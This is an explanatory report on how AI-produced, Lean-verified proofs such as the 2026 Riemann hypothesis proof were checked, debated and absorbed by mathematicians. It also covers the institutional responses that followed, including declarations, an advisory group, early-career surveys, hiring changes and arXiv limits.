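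The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions that Buzzard set out on 12 November. Experts vetted the formal statement, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several kernels accepted the proof. Two of those kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound. Claude wrote con-leche, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), but the certification also rests on checkers that other people wrote. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the kernel nanoda, run separately at the University of Waterloo, checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

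By Alpöge's account in Huxiu, he pointed out the direction for the proof and Claude proposed the key step, a long chain of "theta lifts", each of which turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered much of this mathematics. He first put the written version at over 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000.

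The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human being can claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The association posted the statement a few hours before the proof was certified, and the certification leaves little reason to doubt that the proof is correct. It does not resolve the first objection, because nobody could yet answer an audience's questions about the argument.

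### What the bare fact is worth

Pagel notes that mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". All of these theorems now hold without the "if", whether or not anybody reads the proof. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's code also proves. Eric Bach's later version of the test has to try at most about 106,000 small numbers to test a 100-digit number. If none of them shows that the 100-digit number is composite, it is certainly prime.

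This gain is smaller than it sounds. Hardly anyone thought the hypothesis was false, since computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros. Since 2002, mathematicians have also had a reasonably fast primality test that doesn't rely on any unproven hypothesis. They had hoped to learn from a proof why the primes behave as they do, and perhaps to find methods they could use elsewhere.

### The four-colour debate

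Mathematicians had already argued about an unreadable proof fifty years earlier. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. Their strategy goes back to Alfred Kempe, who published a mistaken proof in 1879.

Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. If one of its countries has only three neighbours, remove that country. The smaller map needs at most four colours, and the three neighbours use at most three of them, so a colour is left for the removed country when we put it back. The original map therefore needs only four colours, which is a contradiction, so a smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain a country with three neighbours.

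Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so Kempe only had to treat the remaining cases similarly. Readers believed his argument for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced the faulty case with nearly 2,000 arrangements of several countries. They showed, largely by hand, that at least one arrangement must occur, and a computer took about 1,200 hours to show that none of them can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours.

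In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it. Nobody could go through Appel and Haken's, so in his view mathematicians who accepted it were relying on a kind of experiment and had changed what "proof" means. Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check a proof and has nothing to do with whether it is one. Gonthier's formal version has since removed the practical worry about checking, but it did not make the cases more enlightening.

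In the 1976 proof of the four-color theorem, people devised the strategy, and the computer only worked through the cases. Anyone could read that strategy in a few pages. In the Riemann proof, much of the strategy is somewhere in the code.

### Proof as a social process

Also in 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through what they do with it. Colleagues hear about the proof, look for holes in it, simplify it, generalise it and test it further each time they use it in their own work, although most published theorems never get this attention.

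One of their examples was a disagreement between American and Japanese topologists, who had calculated the same object and got contradictory answers. The two groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then found another proof supporting the American answer. The weight of evidence decided the matter, as it might have in physics.

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis criticised the people who wanted to prove computer programs correct. They argued that such proofs are so long and dull that nobody would discuss them with a colleague or reuse them, and that the proofs would therefore never go through the process that makes theorems reliable.

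This has aged badly as an argument about correctness. A proof that several kernels accept is more reliable than one that a few referees have read. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents formalised it in Lean. They found 293 false statements, and Masullo's whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This process was social too, but Lean did the checking. The other half of the 1979 argument is about what people do with a theorem after they believe it, and a kernel doesn't affect that.

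### Thurston on understanding

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medallist William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, because he thought "how do mathematicians prove theorems?" was the wrong question. In a passage that Tao quotes, he wrote that the measure of success is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

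Thurston's example was the derivative, from school calculus. One can think of it as the slope of a curve, a speed, a set of rules for manipulating formulas, the best straight-line approximation to a function, or what a curve looks like under a stronger and stronger microscope. All of these fit one formal definition. A student who knows only the definition can check a calculation but will be slow to notice where a derivative might help.

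Thurston also described the decline of his early subject, foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. In the 1970s he proved a series of striking theorems and wrote them up in the usual terse style. Within a few years, people were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He concluded that he had given people answers when they wanted to understand foliations. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into lectures and notes that taught people his way of thinking, and that field grew.

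Thurston applied the same idea to the four-colour theorem. He thought mathematicians wanted to know why the theorem was true, and that the controversy over it had little to do with doubts about its truth.

His experience with foliations suggests that an unexplained proof can do harm, in addition to being of too little use. Bessis quotes a similar fear from the Lean expert Patrick Massot, who said after Math Inc.'s sphere-packing formalisation that AI companies would turn such areas into a "giant radioactive wasteland". The credit had gone to the first formal proof, which left little reward for anyone who would turn it into something others could use.

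### The argument in 2026

DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, returned to the subject after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that a machine-checked proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. Such a proof can also make a conditional theorem unconditional, but they see little value in that. They say that nobody goes through the literature deleting the conditions, and that the interesting part of a conditional theorem is interesting whether or not its condition has been proved.

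They also ask whether the proof checker itself can be trusted, and point to the soundness bugs of summer 2026. A reader of a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on. The Riemann certification is a fairly good answer, since a mistake would have to go undetected by several programs in different languages, two of which have their own proofs of correctness.

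DeMillo and Lipton conclude that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". This goes too far, because such a proof does settle whether the theorem is true, and other proofs can rely on it. Their best point is that producing a proof now takes very little effort, while reading one takes as much as ever, so a company that publishes hundreds of them is asking mathematicians to spend their working lives sorting them. They propose that the company instead pick one result and send somebody to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it and take questions.

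Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, tries to identify what AI-written Lean proofs lack. Citing Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), he sums up the standard criticisms in two points. The code conveys no purpose, and it mixes the main reasoning with supporting detail, so that a reader cannot tell them apart. A good paper conveys the angle its author chose and which steps are weak (and could be improved) or strong (and could be reused).

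Lehalle illustrates the choice of approach with Pythagoras' theorem. One can prove it by cutting up areas or by using similar triangles, which have the same shape. For the second proof, draw a line from the right angle that meets the longest side, c, at a right angle. It splits the triangle into two smaller ones similar to the original, whose longest sides are the original's shorter sides, a and b. The areas of similar triangles are proportional to the squares of their longest sides, and the two small areas add up to the large one, so a² + b² = c². This argument also shows why the theorem works for semicircles, or any other similar shapes, drawn on the three sides. A kernel would accept both proofs, but its output would not show which one leads to further results.

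According to Bessis, mathematicians rewarded theorems because understanding is hard to measure, and people could hardly ever solve a famous problem without inventing good concepts on the way. A solution therefore almost guaranteed that its author had new ideas worth learning. That no longer holds if a machine can prove the theorem without leaving usable concepts. In April 2026 Bessis imagined an AI lab producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he did not expect events to happen exactly this way. Alpöge's proof came seven months later and was eight times as long.

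Bessis predicts that formal mathematics will split into a layer that people can read, like Mathlib, and a layer he calls "Mathslop", which consists of results known to be true through proofs that nobody has understood. He expects that machines will eventually be able to turn Mathslop into readable mathematics, but wrote in April that they could hardly do it.

### Tao's five stages

In his August essay, Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and revises it each time he finds a way to meet it and still fail. This produces a sequence of five stages.

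| Stage | What goes wrong if work stops here | Riemann hypothesis, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a proof | Many of the proofs are wrong | done |
| Verify it | Nobody can explain it | done, in Lean |
| Write it up clearly | Other mathematicians may not absorb it | incomplete drafts |
| Have the community digest and accept it | The result stays outside the main theory | just begun |
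| Build it into textbooks and reference works | – | still to come |

Tao uses "digestion" for the work after verification, in which mathematicians make sense of a result and fit it into what they know. AI can speed up the early stages, but he argues that authors and their tools cannot establish a result by themselves, because other people have to accept it. In the last stage, which he calls canonicalisation, a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and joins the standard toolkit. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. AI depends on it too, because models learn from theories that people have tidied up over centuries.

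In his account of the writing stage, Tao warns that a proof can be too well written. Human authors leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show a reader where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through the difficult papers of Jean Bourgain, a leading analyst, and came to understand how Bourgain thought. If a model polishes every step equally, the text is hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

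If machines produce proofs faster than people can deal with them, a backlog builds up before each later stage. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could explain it, even after Lean had accepted it.

### What a machine's proof can teach

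Tao's stages allow one reply to the critics, that people can digest a machine's proof afterwards and learn from it. The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, gave them a small example to practise on.

The conjecture is about maps defined by polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, a number calculated from the derivatives, shows how much the map stretches areas near each point:

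```text
| 1   2y |
| 0    1 |   =  1·1 − 2y·0  =  1
```

The determinant is 1 everywhere. This map also never sends two points to the same place, since one can recover (x, y) from the result (u, v) as (u − v², v). A nonzero constant determinant guarantees that nearby points go to different places. The conjecture was that, for polynomial maps of complex numbers in any number of variables, it guarantees the same for points far apart.

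In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample he had found with Claude Fable 5. Liu describes it as a degree-7 map in three variables with a constant determinant. To check it, one computes nine derivatives, expands the determinant, confirms that everything except a constant cancels, and evaluates the map at two different points to confirm that it sends them to the same place. Others verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day.

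Unlike the Riemann proof, this one is short enough for a person to check completely. Yet nothing in the calculation explains why the terms cancel or how anyone could have thought of the map, so even a short proof can be opaque. Tao then published an explanation of the counterexample. Digesting an example like this means finding a reason for the cancellation, so that it stops looking like a coincidence and people can judge whether the same mechanism might work elsewhere.

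Some consequences followed immediately from existing theory. Adding a fourth variable that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in four dimensions, and adding more variables gives one in every higher dimension. Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright had shown in 1982 that if the conjecture fails, it fails for some map of degree 3, usually with many more variables, so a simpler-looking counterexample must also exist. Adding variables cannot produce a counterexample in two dimensions, and that case is still open. Liu writes that it is the one experts mostly care about.

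Mathematicians have treated other machine results the same way. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the places. In August, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, found such tables for all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none had been known, including 668. A separate group later analysed their structure. The same month, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the proof and wrote a concise version for experts.

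The full Riemann proof is a much harder test, and people started on it immediately. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems in about 300,000 lines, along with a more compact edition of 76,000. The original was more than fifty times as long as it needed to be. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide derives the hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that bound to thirteen further statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the proof.

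These efforts undermine the claim that an unreadable proof carries only one bit of information, because people extracted a shorter argument from it, which they could not have done from a bare "verified". But mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. AI models drafted much of the explanatory text, which has the weakness Tao describes of dwelling on trivial steps, and the guide still has thirteen gaps that only the Lean code fills. Torres cites Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

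### Did the machine prove what people asked?

At a more basic level, somebody also has to understand what a formal theorem means. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had agreed on a short formal statement long before there was a proof. It was harder for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

The question, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite after a finite time. The official description allows a smooth outside force to stir the fluid in an example of blowup, but most mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one.

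In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it can blow up with a force, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean that a large group of agents wrote. Liu reports that people expected this version to be much easier, and that they disputed who deserved credit and whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

Such doubts are reasonable even when the kernel accepts everything, because the definitions are easy to get wrong. The theorem is that no smooth solution exists for all time, so someone has to define "solution". Suppose the definition required the flow to die away extremely fast at great distances, as the initial flow does. A flow usually loses this property immediately, because pressure acts across the whole fluid at once. One could then prove that "no solution exists" even if the flow never blew up, and Lean would accept the proof. This example is invented, but a reader has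 to know fluid mechanics as well as Lean to rule out similar mistakes.

DeMillo and Lipton recall that, long before computers, Euler's formula for solids, corners − edges + faces = 2, had a proof before anyone had defined precisely which solids it covered. The formula holds for a cube, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many corners, edges and faces and gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Finding a good definition took about a century of counterexamples. People found those exceptions by arguing over a proof they could read, which is hard to do with 230,000 lines of code.

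In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, which would answer the question most people had in mind. Their Lean library has about 600,000 lines, but Liu reports that nobody has checked the proof independently and that the two have not released its numerical part. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that authors in this area had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they had written it up in a form they could explain. That is unsatisfying here because, as Lehalle points out, mathematicians made Navier–Stokes a famous problem expecting to learn a great deal on the way to a solution.

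### Are the readers following the machine?

A machine guides mathematicians when it supplies a question or a route and they follow it. Rubinstein is studying an argument that Claude largely supplied and trying to learn the steps in the order Claude put them. That is a form of guidance, although Alpöge set the direction and a person decided to read the proof. Someone who only compiles Alpöge's code is not following Claude's route, and neither is someone who removes the "if" from an old theorem, which requires only the result.

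Unlike a normal guide, however, the code doesn't point anything out. Pagel expects it to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows what or where they are. Readers have to decide for themselves which of the millions of lines contain an idea.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof with "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but professional players later studied the program's games and changed how they played. They could test a new move in their next game, whereas mathematicians will need longer to find out whether chains of theta lifts help with other problems.

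Within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, the AI company Axiom extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has formalised for it. This early result shows that the method can be reused, but because Axiom has AI agents of its own, it is little evidence that mathematicians have learned to think with the method.

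## How have mathematicians changed their institutions in response?

Between June and December 2026, mathematicians signed declarations about AI, founded an association and an advisory group, and began to reconsider how they hire, teach and publish. By September, few of those involved doubted that machines would keep finding proofs, but they disagreed about whether to use the machines and who should be responsible for the results.

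### The Leiden Declaration

The first joint response grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, when no language model had yet solved a famous open problem. A working group of 16, including Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame, spent the next eight months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) and published it on 2 June 2026.

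The group wants to preserve the principles that a proof should bring both certainty and understanding, that a named person should take credit and responsibility for it, and that nobody should need proprietary equipment to follow it. It therefore recommends that authors disclose their tools in a separate section of each paper, look for earlier work that a model's output may draw on without citation, and never credit an AI system as an author. It also wants mathematical societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, and governments to pay for public computing as an alternative to companies' systems.

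Signatories may use AI or avoid it. The group only asks them to consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would do, and whether protecting these values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reports that the International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, although the union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. More than 130 people had signed by the day of publication, and the declaration's website later listed 2,616 signatories. Weinreich complains that the text leaves signatories generous room for interpretation.

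### Three reactions in September

OpenAI's announcement of its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September provoked a sharper reaction. Three days later 25 Fields medallists, among them Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argue, as Bessis does, that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. AI companies treat the solution itself as the goal, and the medallists fear that a rapid supply of "true/false" answers will destroy opportunities for new ideas to develop. They call for urgent action but propose no specific rules. Weinreich counted about 8,000 endorsements by late September.

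More than 100 mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) on 9 September, after Weinreich had received about 150 emails in response to his essay. Members publicly promise not to work with commercial AI companies, even as consultants, and not to publish AI-generated mathematical writing, including lecture notes and referee reports. AHM's *Members* lists an optional third promise, not to use AI models in research at all. By 21 October the association had 1,008 members, and 654 of them had made the third promise, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). That is about an eighth of the number who endorsed the medallists' text, which does not require anyone to change how they work. The association has also set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policy, according to AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics*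 (2026).

After OpenAI approached some mathematicians about an external board, they formed an independent group instead, with the company's agreement. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026), another member, writes that members are unpaid and that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

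The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts AGMAI, which advises the companies. Vakil is president of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), but AGMAI is not one of the society's committees. The society has a separate committee, described in AMS's *Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community*, that covers research, publishing, education and the part mathematics plays in developing AI.

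### AGMAI's advice and OpenAI's release

On 21 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had started training it 24 days earlier, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) asked mathematicians how a company should release such results and received over 600 replies. Its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

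The rest of the advice is for companies that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a proof, they should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody does, the company should search the literature for related ideas and cite them, have a model rewrite the proof in the normal style, and put it in a repository that no AI company controls. It should also publish the prompts, the running time and the estimated cost, and formalise the proof as far as possible. When it releases many results at once, it should report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve.

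AGMAI wants the companies to help pay for people to understand the proofs, but wants existing non-profit institutions to distribute the money. Otherwise a company that had already chosen which problems to solve could also choose which solutions mathematicians study.

A week later OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. It followed some of the advice by giving the approximate number of problems it had tried and supplying Lean proofs for just under half of the manuscripts, but it had not stopped testing problems on private models. AHM's *Statements* (2026) accuses OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central premise and describes the release as "a demonstration of power". This criticism applies more to the testing than to the release, because AGMAI also wanted companies to publish significant results as soon as possible. AGMAI's members acknowledge that they have no decision-making power at any company.

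### The Royal Society meeting

In Britain, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, on 16 September about the danger AI might pose to humanity. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argues that mathematicians should speak up because they can see how fast AI is developing without relying on the companies' publicity. The signatories wanted Nurse to declare an AI "emergency". Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubts that a conference was the response they had in mind.

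Ben Green and Jonathan Keating, both at Oxford, convened that conference on 29 October. More than 300 people came and over 750 watched online. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that Green opened the conference by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat". The speakers discussed how AI is used to find and check proofs, and how it affects publishing, recognition and people at the start of their careers.

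Richard DeMillo, who had criticised unreadable machine proofs, took the meeting as official recognition of the problem. His blog post, Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), quotes the society as saying that its summary note reflects the range of views expressed. The society offers the note as an account of a discussion, unlike AGMAI's list of things for companies to do.

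### What graduate students and postdocs fear

Famous mathematicians with secure jobs had dominated the debate, so three members of MIT's mathematics department surveyed people without such jobs. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85% were graduate students. Of those surveyed, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

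The 70% figure doesn't show how far each person's chances had fallen, so it doesn't mean that 70% of young mathematicians are leaving. The sample was also not random. The survey spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts, and that release may have changed people's minds again.

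In the written answers, one respondent feared that administrators would buy a professor AI tokens for a twentieth of the cost of a postdoc. Another thought it just as plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise, because the field would need more people to keep up with the machines. A third described a research group that had agreed to work on some problems with little use of AI. A visiting student from outside the group heard about the work and later sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof of one of the results.

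### Hiring and doctoral training

For decades, departments have mainly rewarded people for proving theorems. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss what should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give less weight to the first proof of a result, especially when AI can produce the argument with relatively little work, and more to posing questions, maintaining formal libraries and turning a machine's verified proof into something people can read.

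Job applicants could submit explanatory videos, and departments could accept research statements without future plans. The report gives no reason for leaving out the plans, but somebody else could give the problems in a detailed plan to a model.

Qi Guo has proposed a harsher rule for credit, which would subtract whatever AI can reproduce. Taken literally, it would leave little credit for Ronnie Cheng's matroid paper, because Danus found an equivalent proof without seeing the paper. It would also reduce the credit for old work every time a model improved. The Harvard participants, by contrast, want to value the expertise people gain from an independent proof or from partial progress, even when AI-generated work overlaps with it.

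In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that papers alone should no longer count as decisive evidence of ability. They would give more weight to talks, discussion, mentoring and collaborative work when judging candidates, and would use oral examinations more in graduate education. Answering questions about a borrowed proof for an hour is harder than putting one's name on it. But such assessments take much more of everyone's time than counting papers, and they may favour fluent speakers. The Harvard report concedes that many of its own changes may temporarily add to faculty workloads.

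Doctoral programmes have a similar problem, because a student can have AI do the problem sets and parts of the dissertation. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that another person could always have done much of this work. However, AI can now produce fluent but incorrect mathematics in bulk. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, a guide for students, Aougab (2026) recommends keeping to tried methods of learning, sharing ideas with other people and organising with fellow students over working conditions.

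One survey respondent wanted supervisors to keep giving students small projects even when ChatGPT could do them. The respondent's own first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed, and through it the respondent found a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. Jacob Tsimerman, by contrast, has stopped taking graduate students because he did not know how to guarantee them a research career, according to Weinreich.

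Most of these ideas are still recommendations, and it will take at least one round of hiring to see which departments act on them.

### Papers without a responsible person

On 1 October, arXiv, the preprint server where mathematicians post papers before journals publish them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. The total number of submissions can still rise if more people submit.

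Each additional paper submitted to a journal needs a referee. The Leiden working group suggests that mathematical organisations require a human description of the central arguments in machine-made proofs, and formal verification where appropriate. One survey respondent proposes that journals reject any paper whose author cannot supply a video lecture explaining it. Weinreich expects AI companies to offer machines as referees, and doubts that mathematicians will find much prestige in checking large numbers of AI-generated papers.

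The manuscripts signed only "OpenAI" conflict with most of these proposals. A reader who sees only a company's name doesn't know whom to ask about a doubtful step or invite to give a talk. The Harvard participants suggest that large groups specify who did the analysis, validation and writing, as laboratory scientists do. If the roles are not clearly separate, the authors should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for it, even if Lean has accepted the proof.

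Weinreich proposes replacing authorship with co-ownership. Anyone who could show that they understood a paper as well as an author does would be entitled to become a co-owner, even after publication. This would give mathematicians a reason to take on a manuscript that nobody yet understands. It would also be slow, because explaining an entire paper to a sceptical audience often takes, he estimates, a whole graduate course.

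### From refusal to full adoption

Weinreich's best reason for opposing all use of AI is that people come to understand an argument by writing it. A paper used to show that its author had done this work, but an AI-written paper does not. He compares a mathematician who passes on a machine's proof to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but has only relayed the grandmasters' moves. Weinreich wants departments to reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotion.

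His argument gives people a good reason to keep writing their own proofs. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore a machine's proof, because the experts who rewrote the unit distance proof clearly learned something from it. A department would also find it hard to check that a paper was AI-free.

Many people take a position between refusal and adoption. Liu places Commelin and colleagues (2026) in this group; their recommendations, in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, came out of the same conference as the Leiden Declaration. Brune and van Erven (2026) welcome AI in their Dutch draft plan, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, but insist that people remain responsible for understanding a result, judging its value and vouching for its correctness. This position is attractive because mathematicians can benefit from the machines without giving up what they value,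 and colleagues who refuse AI can still belong to the same profession. But it depends on disclosure, and a company that publishes on its own website can ignore a journal's rules.

People in this middle group also differ in what they expect of the machines. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a release in which Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects AI to do more and more of the technical work, while people remain essential for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas. In this report's terms, the machine would assist. The Harvard participants also plan for proofs that machines find and people explain, which is closer to guidance. The unit distance proof, in which the model supplied the key idea, fits the Harvard view better.

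András Juhász, who used neural networks to study knots, argues for adopting AI in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He wants to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people or machines make the discoveries, and sees no reason to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He also wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding and proof have changed before, and that no one person could fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups even when people had written all of it.

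Liu's deliberately exaggerated sketch places at the far end people who think AI has already superseded human mathematics, so that doing it by hand wastes time and money. Their best argument is that a theorem is equally true and useful whoever proves it. This argument is strong when somebody needs the result for another purpose, but weaker for most of pure mathematics, where, according to *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026), theorems were always the residue of work whose product was human understanding.

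### Who controls the strongest models?

All these positions leave mathematicians with little say over the strongest models, which companies keep to themselves for weeks or months. After OpenAI's announcement of 21 September, anyone working on a well-known problem had to wait 15 days to find out whether the company was about to publish a solution. This uncertainty can discourage people from working on the problems that most interest their colleagues, even if no model has solved them.

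Companies also have their own reasons for choosing problems. The Leiden working group notes that mathematics is useful for advertising, and that machine-checkable proofs provide almost unlimited feedback for training models. It also fears a drift towards problems that machines can handle, which would give the companies influence over the direction of research.

Access to commercial models is also unequal. Of the 181 survey respondents who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% paid at least partly themselves, 23% had help from a department or university, 20% had help from a supervisor or research group, and 12% had free access from an AI company. One respondent feared that the job market would become a class struggle between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't.

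The Leiden working group wants public laboratories that are financially independent of industry. AGMAI has suggested a quicker remedy, according to a summary of its advice by the mathematician Capucci (2026). He writes that the companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models than by solving problems themselves. Equal access would let many more people decide which problems the machines attempt. Mathematicians would probably also submit many more papers to arXiv and the journals. Equal access would not help the 654 AHM members who have promised not to use the models.
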